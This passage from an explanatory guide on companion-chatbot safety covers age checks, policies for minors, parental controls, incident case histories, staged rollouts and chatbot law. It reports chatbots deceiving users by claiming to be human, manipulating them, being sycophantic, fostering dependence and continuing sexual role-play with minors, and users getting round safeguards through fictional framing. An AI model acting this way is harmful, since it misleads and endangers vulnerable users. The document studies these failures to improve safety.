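| Estimation from behaviour | Nothing extra, but software analyses everyone's activity | Some adults write like teenagers, and some teenagers write like adults |
| Face estimation | A live selfie, usually to an outside company | A photograph cannot separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old |
| Identity document | Name, face and exact birth date, usually to an outside company | A minor borrows a document, or an adult has none |
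| Signal from the device or app store | An age range | Several people share the device, or its owner entered the wrong age |

Stated age identifies only minors who are honest. About 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million US accounts belong to people who registered as minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). That count leaves out minors who lied about their age, which *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes as easy to do on the platform.

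Companies try to catch some of the others by estimating age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists clues such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the chatbot and how long the account has existed. Character.AI looked at which characters a user chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

OpenAI's age-estimation system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026. With some 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. OpenAI may have improved the system since. The figure also doesn't cover adults mistaken for minors, which matters because a system could avoid missing any minors by treating everyone as a child.

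Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to pick out Reddit posts by teenagers. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model found 74% of those by teenagers, and the published figures imply that it wrongly picked about 1.6% of the rest. About 95% of its picks were correct in this sample, where teenagers wrote nearly a third of the posts. If they had written only a tenth, about 84% of its picks would have been correct at the same error rates. Nobody verified the posters' real ages, and a chatbot operator has far more information about a user than a single post.

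The main public tests of facial age estimation come from NIST, the US standards agency. In 2024 the best algorithm for 13- to 16-year-olds, from the British company Yoti, was wrong by 1.88 years on average, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a cutoff of 18 would pass about a fifth of people on their sixteenth birthday. Raising the cutoff to 21 would pass fewer than 2% of them, but would also reject about two-thirds of people on their twentieth birthday.

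In an earlier NIST test of algorithms that estimate age from photos, between 4.7% and 35.3% of under-age people in one set of photos were wrongly passed, depending on the developer, Biometric Update reported. The test used a cutoff of 25 to leave a wide margin. NIST has tested newer algorithms since, so current products may do better.

An identity document gives an exact birth date, but the user has to trust whoever checks it. OpenAI uses the company Persona, which can compare the document with a selfie and deletes both within seven days. OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Yoti deletes the material immediately after checking it and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. An app-store signal can reveal even less. The messaging platform Discord accepts an age range from Apple's App Store without seeing a birth date,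 though the range is only as accurate as Apple's information.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose an app has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and an age estimator that correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults.

minors missed = 0.10 × 100,000 = 10,000

minors restricted = 0.90 × 100,000 = 90,000

adults restricted = 0.10 × 900,000 = 90,000

Half of the people the app restricts are therefore adults, because there are nine times as many adults for the estimator to get wrong.

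The operator chooses the threshold, as with a crisis detector. The next table shows the effect of moving it, assuming the estimator's scores for minors and adults form two bell curves of equal width.

| Share of minors found | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of those restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20,000 | 38,000 | 32% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 161,000 | 63% |
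| 99% | 1,000 | 366,000 | 79% |

Compared with the second row, the last row has 9,000 more minors identified and about 276,000 more adults restricted, or roughly 31 adults for each extra minor.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the restriction does. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager keeps the account but loses some features until they prove their age. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it would apply the under-18 experience when it could not confidently confirm someone's age, which favours the lower rows. If an account shows signs of belonging to a minor, Anthropic disables it until the owner passes a check, so an adult flagged by mistake loses more.

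A second check can correct many of these mistakes. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Character.AI first analysed account data, then asked flagged users who disagreed for a selfie, and requested a document only if the selfie check failed. In the example, 820,000 of the million users would not have to show their face. But the second check would not catch the 10,000 minors the estimator missed, because the app would never ask them for a selfie.

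### What operators do with minors

Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. Character.AI admitted teenagers for years. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, it announced that it would end their open-ended chats by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day. Afterwards, teenagers could still make images and reread old conversations.

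The ban's future depends partly on a new owner. On 2 December 2026 the bankrupt company declared Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder for the platform, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises not to transfer under-18 accounts or their data to the buyer. But it can exclude only the minors it knows about, so the account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult would presumably be transferred.

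Meta, which offers AI characters on Instagram and its other apps, announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to them until it had built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant.

OpenAI allows users aged 13 and over and changes the product for minors. It began rolling out age prediction in January 2026 and launched a fuller teen version on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The teen version also includes break reminders and a study mode that guides pupils through problems.

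The most detailed outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch.

In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that the institute's testers first tried to get the system to identify them as minors. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT took that age into account in a reply, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version. A week of staged conversations may lack clues that a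 real teenager's account would provide. An adult writing a story might also type "I'm 13", so the sentence doesn't prove the user's age, but it could at least trigger an age check.

On accounts in teen mode, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult more often than before, but it became less likely to direct them to professional help. For prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of teen mode from that of any other changes OpenAI made in those weeks, but this one gives no sign that teen mode improved these referrals. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking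 to me."

### What parents can control

A parent who links their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can set quiet hours, manage some settings and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, but cannot read the conversations. This protects a teenager who confides something they are not ready to say at home, but it means the parent depends on the alerts.

In the institute's tests, those alerts rarely came. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, sometimes for an hour, and no parent received a message. The four alerts that arrived were all for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI later said that alerts can take several hours to start working on a new link, but Fowler reports failures well after that. Waiting for a pattern of worrying conversations reduces false alarms, but it misses a teenager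 who describes a plan for self-harm on the first night.

A teenager can also avoid the controls by opening a second account that their parents don't know about. Testers escaped study mode, a control that parents set for homework, by deleting the "@study" that ChatGPT had added to the start of their messages.

Parents may not know which problem to look for. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts about AI companions in Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers. Similar shares of parents (16%) and teenagers (19%) raised attachment and dependence. But parents who worried the chatbot was replacing people mostly meant that their child had stopped talking to them, while teenagers also described losing time with friends and romantic partners. People who post about a problem are not typical, so the percentages do not show how common dependence is.

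### The dispute over excluding minors

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI attributed its ban to concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That concern applies to companions in general, because a filter can remove sexual material but leaves a character that is always available and never tires of the user. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advises the institute, told Fowler that teenagers are especially sensitive to this because feeling understood is so rewarding at their age.

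Filters do not work perfectly either. In one post that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, a user described a character that continued a sexual role-play after the user said they were underage. Excluding minors avoids relying on filters to handle thousands of such conversations correctly. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, called the ban "a step in the right direction" in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

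The same collection of posts shows what teenagers can lose. One person had tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with anyone else. Another had practised telling a crush how they felt. Someone who had used an app to manage their mental health could no longer do so because they were a minor. Some accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else.

Suddenly cutting off access to a chatbot may be dangerous for the minors most attached to it. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a teenager who cried for days and another who had turned to the app when friends or a therapist were not available. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that, before the ban took effect, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that it could put some young people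 at risk of self-harm and asked the state to issue a public announcement. Supporters and opponents of the ban can both cite this grief, since it shows how strong the attachments had become and how painful it is to break them.

These accounts matter less than how many teenagers got around the ban, moved to another app or felt better a few months later, but the public evidence on those questions is largely anecdotal. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that some minors still got in, based partly on conversations young people share on TikTok. Character.AI may have the data for a better answer, because it introduced its age checks gradually, and at first apparently only in the United States. Comparing American users with Canadian ones over those weeks could show how many supposed adults stopped using the app when the checks began.

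For adults, the main drawback is the loss of privacy. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that users whom ChatGPT had mistaken for teenagers objected to giving more personal details to correct the error. OpenAI acknowledges that safety conflicts with privacy and freedom, and its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teenagers' safety first. Adults can stop the company from estimating their age by verifying it, but they must show Persona their face or a document.

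Promises about data also have to hold after a change of owner. Hong reports that Character.AI proposed to sell information that included private chats, location-related data and internal risk scores for users it had flagged, and that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The company replied that the buyer would run the platform and was not a data broker. Even so, a score that one company calculated to protect a user can pass to another company that the user never chose.

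Banning minors is easier to justify for a companion chatbot than for a general assistant, which teenagers also use to study. Fowler wants ChatGPT limited to adults until its protections work, but a ban would give a 15-year-old who needs help with algebra a reason to claim to be 18. Judging by the institute's tests, that teenager could then use the adult version for at least a week. A restricted version that is good enough to use gives young people less reason to lie about their age, though it still has to protect those who give their real age.

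Lantern sells a relationship with Nora, so it could reasonably exclude minors from open-ended chat. If it already has teenage users, it should give them several weeks' notice, let them download their conversations and tell them where to find human support. Adults mistakenly flagged as minors should be able to prove their age with their choice of an app-store signal, a selfie or a document. Lantern needs to keep only a record of whether the user is over 18.

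## Adding safeguards after launch

An imaginary service like Lantern can have an age check and a crisis protocol before its first user signs up. Most real operators added such safeguards after something had gone wrong, often under pressure from journalists, regulators or bereaved families. In nearly all of the best-known cases, which date from 2016 to 2025, somebody had raised the problem beforehand.

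Some of these cases involve deaths, and much of the public evidence comes from lawsuits. A family's claim in court is an allegation until the company concedes it or a court rules on it, and a settlement usually involves neither. People who find the subject distressing can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

### Tay and Bing chat

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it and would repeat a phrase on request. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Two days later, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. Microsoft may have been too confident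 because it already ran a popular chatbot, XiaoIce, in China. Tay's successor, Zo, arrived that December and avoided talking about politics.

In February 2023 Microsoft began letting people from a waiting list try a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, and in long conversations it could produce threats or declarations of love. During a two-hour chat, it urged Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. A user in an earlier trial had complained on a Microsoft forum in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against rushing.

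Microsoft acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke answers in a tone it had not intended. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, it limited conversations to five turns, a software change that did not require retraining the model. According to Microsoft, most people had been finding their answer within five turns, so the typical user lost little. People who enjoyed long chats complained, and the company began to relax the limit within days.

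### Replika and Snapchat's My AI

Replika's operator, Luka, had much longer to act. Luka was an early customer of OpenAI's GPT-3, and in 2020 OpenAI staff were already debating the risks of using the model for companionship. In January 2023 the news site Vice reported complaints that some characters had become sexually aggressive. At the start of February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited the danger to children and emotionally fragile people, and said the app asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check their age.

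The authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and, before the order, had no way of keeping minors out, although the company claimed to exclude them. Replika had by then run for more than five years without an age check. The authority also found the later age checks inadequate. These findings carry more weight than allegations, but they concern privacy law, and the authority did not find that Replika had damaged anyone's mental health.

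Snap released My AI, a chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat, which is popular with teenagers, to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023. Snap already had each user's stated birth date, but My AI did not use it reliably. In March, a campaigner posing as a 13-year-old girl told My AI about a planned trip with a 31-year-old man, and it gave friendly advice instead of raising an alarm. On 4 April, Snap announced that the chatbot would now take users' birth dates into account and that it would temporarily block people who misused the service. It opened My AI to all users two weeks later.

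Snap reported at the time that only 0.01% of My AI's answers broke its rules. By June, people had sent the chatbot more than 10 billion messages. At one answer per message, that rate would mean about a million answers that broke the rules, although Snap said that in many of the violations it had found, the chatbot had only repeated rude words back to the user.

In October 2023, Britain's data protection regulator provisionally found that Snap might have failed to assess the risks to children properly before launching its chatbot, My AI. The regulator closed the case without a penalty in May 2024, after accepting a revised assessment. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice, but a referral does not establish wrongdoing.

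### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide that February at 14. Garcia alleged that he had formed an intense attachment to a character and become isolated, and that the company had marketed a dangerous, untested product without adequate safeguards. The general risk had been public since at least March 2023, when newspapers reported the suicide of a Belgian man who had spent six weeks confiding in a character on Chai, another companion app.

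Around the time of the lawsuit, about eight months after Sewell's death, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directed users to a lifeline when they typed certain phrases about self-harm. It also promised a notice after an hour of use and a more restricted model for minors. The company banned open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025.

A federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed in May 2025. The judge was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, a ruling that could have ended the case early. In January 2026, before trial, Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders, agreed to settle with Garcia. ABC 17 News reported that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas and did not immediately release the terms.

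Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) described the settlement as an agreement "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). So no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

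When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so neither the lawsuits against it nor its delay in adding safeguards is likely to be the whole explanation. In December it still faced other private suits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business…* (2026).

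### ChatGPT and *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. They allege that over several months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged his messages repeatedly and that the company did nothing.

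The Raines argue that OpenAI already blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI conceded on the day of the filing that, in general, ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but in November 2025 it denied responsibility for Adam's death. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information elsewhere, and had broken the terms of use. It also argued that he had got around warnings by presenting his questions as research for a fictional character, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

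OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the lawsuit and five and a half months after Adam's death. Adults could not name a trusted contact until May 2026.

The courts are still far from deciding who is right. In January 2026 a judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The cases share the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines. Coordination lets one court in San Francisco handle the common evidence and legal questions, but it is not a ruling on whether the claims are true. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the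 plaintiffs, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

State governments have since sued OpenAI too, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight attorneys general on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to build dependence. The families who sued have a harder task than the states. A claim about misleading statements depends on what a company told its customers, so the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Four more private plaintiffs also sued on 14 October, and their lawyers expect the new cases to join the coordinated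 ones.

### Meta's guidelines and "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, exchanged romantic messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". It repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. In March 2025 he set out to visit, fell while hurrying for a train, and died of his injuries three days later. He had recently had episodes of confusion, and his family had tried to persuade him not to go.

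Reuters told his story in August 2025 and also revealed Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots. These allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children and did not prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the passages about children a mistake, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta's staff had considered how the chatbots could behave with children and approved it in writing, whereas in most of the other cases a company overlooked a danger or acted slowly.

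A notice in the chat labeled the messages as AI-generated, but it scrolled out of view as the conversation went on. The changes Meta announced that August restricted what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers, so they would not have protected a 76-year-old man. His death does not appear to have led to a lawsuit.

| Product | Missing safeguard | First substantial remedy | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
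| Tay | Protection against users who fed it abuse | Shutdown | About 16 hours from launch |
| Bing chat | A limit on long conversations | Five turns per conversation | 10 days from launch |
| Replika | An age check | An age check, which the regulator found inadequate | More than 5 years from launch |
| My AI | Reliable use of the user's stated age | Answers that take age into account | 5 weeks from first release |
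| Character.AI | Crisis referrals and limits for minors | A lifeline pop-up and a plan for a stricter teen model | About 8 months from Sewell Setzer's death |
| ChatGPT | Parental controls, and escalation when a user is in danger | Parental controls with alerts | 5½ months from Adam Raine's death |
| Meta's personas | A ban on claiming to be human, and on romance with children | Removal of the passages about children | More than 4 months from Thongbue Wongbandue's death |

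The delays are measured from different starting points, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The failures that companies addressed quickly were ones anyone could see in a screenshot. When harm happened in private, remedies took months or years and usually came when a lawsuit, a regulator or a reporter made the problem public.

### When the remedy hurts people

Soon after the Italian order in February 2023, Luka blocked erotic role-play in Replika everywhere, including for adults who had paid for it. Users said their partners had turned cold overnight, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted suicide prevention resources. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February. Much of this distress was avoidable, because Luka could have kept minors out with an age check and left adults' characters as they were.

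Julian De Freitas, who later led the audit of goodbyes, studied the episode with colleagues in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They found that users saw the updated companion as a different character, and that those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the old character and think less of the new one. In further experiments, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other products they used. These findings rely on self-reports, some about imagined losses, but they suggest that users are hurt by losing a particular character, and that an operator cannot make up for the loss by offering a better one.

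People react to such a loss very differently. Communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of the app Soulmate when it closed in 2023 for her paper *Deletion, departure, death*. Some described the closure as a bereavement and others as an inconvenience, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another app.

The same problem arose with a general assistant when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. It launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT the same day, without warning users. Within days it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. In a 2026 paper, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o protest that followed the withdrawal. Some people had built their work around the model, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the lack of choice turned private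 complaints into a campaign about users' rights. People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common serious grief was.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the date. OpenAI reported that by then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, but that could still be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

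Bringing a model back can also prolong a danger. In August 2025, OpenAI restored the model that the Raines blamed in their lawsuit later that month. The warmth that users missed was harmless in itself, but the model was also unusually ready to agree with people who were losing touch with reality. OpenAI had no version that kept the warmth without this sycophancy, or at least none that these users accepted. An operator that tests the two traits separately before launch is less likely to have to choose between keeping both and removing both.

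### Would earlier safeguards have prevented these harms?

Safeguards that blocked the messages would almost certainly have prevented the harm in the cases of Tay and Bing, because the harm consisted of the messages themselves. For example, a chatbot that stops after five turns cannot hold a disturbing two-hour conversation.

It is less certain that a safeguard would have prevented Thongbue Wongbandue's death, although the lack of one was closely linked to the cause. He travelled to meet the chatbot, believing it was a real woman because it had told him so. He would have had much less reason to go if it had told him it was an AI and had never given him an address. But he was confused and might not have believed it, and the fall that led to his death could have happened on any journey.

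Nobody can know whether earlier safeguards would have helped the two teenagers. OpenAI's strongest point is that ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If that is right, adding helpline referrals earlier would have changed nothing, but the system also seems to have detected danger repeatedly without doing anything more. Ending the conversation might have led him to talk to someone, or to use another chatbot, which OpenAI argues he had already done. An alert could have told his parents something they did not know, which makes alerts the most promising of the remedies OpenAI later added. But an alert works only if a parent has linked the accounts and it arrives in time, and alerts often failed to arrive in time in the 2026 tests of ChatGPT's teen mode.

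OpenAI's argument about its terms of use is weaker. Those terms may matter in court, but a crisis protocol is meant for people who talk about suicide, and forbidding them to talk about it does not protect them.

Individual cases also cannot show how often chatbots cause harm. Roughly 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died at that rate,

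1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000

of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would leave conversations about it. If ChatGPT raised their risk by 1%, it would cause about 1,080 deaths a year, and if it lowered their risk by 1%, it would prevent as many. A list of tragic cases would look much the same either way. Illness that began before the person used a chatbot makes each case harder still to interpret, although someone who is already ill can also be the person a bad answer harms most.

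Selective evidence adds to the difficulty. Lawyers choose which parts of a transcript to quote, companies quote other parts in reply, and people whom a chatbot helped through a bad night rarely appear in court. A memo or forum post that predicted a disaster is easy to find afterward, but few people look for warnings of disasters that never happened.

The cases do support narrower conclusions. A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote, internal documents show what a company knew or permitted, and the date of a remedy shows whether the company could have acted sooner. Snap took five weeks to start using a birth date it already had, and Microsoft took ten days to limit conversations, so cost and technical difficulty do not explain why these safeguards were missing at launch.

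Companies also argue that some harms appear only at scale. Microsoft defended the Bing preview by saying that it could not find every problem in a laboratory. This is correct for rare harms, because a small trial will probably not include a single case. But the argument does not excuse most of the failures described here. One person posing as a child exposed My AI's problem in a single conversation, and Meta's staff could have found theirs by reading their own guidelines. A few testers can usually find out whether a failure is possible, even if only wide use shows how often it happens and which unusual users it affects.

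### Releasing a change in stages

Suppose Lantern has a million weekly users and wants to move Nora to a new model. It could switch everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or start with a random 1% of users and increase the share in steps. The next table assumes that the new model causes a severe incident for one user in 100,000 each week, and Lantern's staff hear about only one incident in ten.

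| Share of users on the new model | Expected severe incidents in a week | Chance that at least one happens | Chance that staff hear of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A small first stage therefore limits how many people a bad model can hurt, but it will almost never reveal a harm this rare. A lack of reported incidents at 1% is almost no evidence that expanding to 100% is safe. Reporting matters as much as the size of the stage. If staff heard about every incident, the chance of noticing one at the 10% stage would rise from 10% to 63%.

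Lantern can learn more from warning signs that occur often enough to count. If its users resemble ChatGPT's, about 15 of the first 10,000 will show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Trained staff could review Nora's replies to all 15, if the privacy notice has told users that staff may read their conversations. They could also compare how often each version of Nora claims to be human or ignores a user's goodbye.

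Because Lantern chose the first users at random, those still on the old model form the comparison group that the court cases lack. If distress rises equally in both groups, the new model is probably not the cause. The comparison works only if users stay on the version they started with for weeks, because dependence takes that long to develop. Lantern could use the same method to test new safeguards, which can also do harm.

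Lantern should decide in advance what would stop the rollout and who has the authority to stop it. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback restored a version that was also sycophantic, so an operator needs a previous version that has passed its current safety tests. Because a rollback can take hours, the operator also needs a quicker remedy to use in the meantime, such as changing the system prompt or limiting conversation length.

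### Recording incidents

Lantern should record every serious complaint so that staff can spot patterns and respond to them. Each record should include the date, the version of the model and system prompt, which safeguards were active, what Nora replied and what staff did about it. Complaints come through customer support, app reviews, parents, journalists and researchers, so someone has to collect them in one place. Replika's users were complaining publicly about sexual advances weeks before the Italian order, and a tester of Bing's chatbot complained publicly months before its launch.

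An incident log should include near misses, such as a conversation in which Nora gave a dangerous answer but the user was not harmed. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they reveal a fault sooner.

The log will contain intimate material, so Lantern should delete identifying details once it no longer needs them. If Lantern were sold, the log could pass to the buyer. The News International reports that the 42 attorneys general who objected to the sale of Character.AI want its buyer to remain bound by the company's original privacy promises.

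### Giving notice and a way back

How much notice to give depends on what is changing. If Nora has begun to encourage self-harm, Lantern should stop it within hours and explain afterwards. If the company only wants a cheaper model or a new personality, it has no reason to surprise users and could give them several weeks' warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it made this second kind of change as if it were urgent.

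Character.AI's bankruptcy notice handled part of this well. *An Update on Character.ai* warned users of a possible closure, said that paid subscriptions remained active, and explained how to export or delete data, where to find support, and when the sale process was expected to end. The later announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, promised that existing users would keep their characters and chat histories under the new owner, with completion expected around 31 December. The sale includes the AI models, which should help the characters stay recognisable. If the new owner later replaces those models, however, a user could have every old message and still feel that the character has gone.

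Lantern's notice should come from the company, not from Nora. A character that tells an attached user it is about to disappear would put the same pressure on them as the needy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. A plain message is enough: "On 1 March we will move Nora to a new model. Her style may feel different. You can download your conversations, and until 1 May you can switch back in Settings."

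Lantern can let users go back to a familiar tone, a favourite story or, for adults, romantic role-play, but it should not restore a model that fails its crisis tests, however many people ask for it. It could instead try to give the new model the old one's manner and let some of the users who miss the old model judge the result. Before removing the option to go back, staff should check who still uses it. Even if only 0.1% of users do, they may be mostly the people who will find the change hardest, and these people should get a direct message with details of human support.

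Nobody appears to have tested whether advance notice or temporary access to the old version reduces users' grief or only postpones it. Lantern could test the effect of notice by randomly assigning users to get two, four or eight weeks' warning of the same change, then asking volunteers from each group how they are a month after it.

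## Meeting the legal duties

For years, companies mostly chose their own remedies when a chatbot went wrong, but legislators are now making some of those remedies compulsory. In 2026 they introduced about 125 chatbot bills in 37 US states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Twelve states now have laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered chatbots of every kind since 2 August 2026.

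An operator should read the statutes, because summaries can mislead. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* describes a New York notice stating that the AI is a computer program unable to feel human emotions. The text in force, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, so Lantern can leave out the sentence about emotion.

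### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Nora's provider is Lantern, even though Lantern rents the model. The information must be clear and reach the user by the first interaction, but Article 50 does not require reminders after that.

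The disclosure duty does not apply when the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on Article 50 in July, and on its page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* it tells providers to interpret this exception narrowly, because it deprives people of transparency. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons objected that the test is still too abstract for small companies without legal staff.

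Lantern could argue that the exception covers Nora, because it sells Nora as an AI character and nearly everyone in the persuasion experiment knew without a label that they were talking to an AI. But the argument would only spare Lantern from adding a label, and if it failed, Lantern could be fined. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as John (2026) reports in *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August*. For small companies the lower figure applies, so if Lantern's turnover were €10 million, the fine could be up to €300,000.

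### California

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to say that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators must also tell every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, but they do not have to give adults timed reminders. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

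A second law, SB 1119, regulates the product's design as well. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with other bills on children's internet use. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes these bills, and the full text of SB 1119 is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits under-18s must by default turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations. It must also limit minors to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. If Lantern excludes minors, it avoids most of these duties but must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so.

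SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including a reminder every three hours. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it would normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties don't begin until July. On a plain reading, California will have no specific duty to remind minors for those six months. Another bill that would amend the same section was still in committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*, so operators should check what became of it. It is safer to leave the old reminders on until the replacement duties begin.

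### New York

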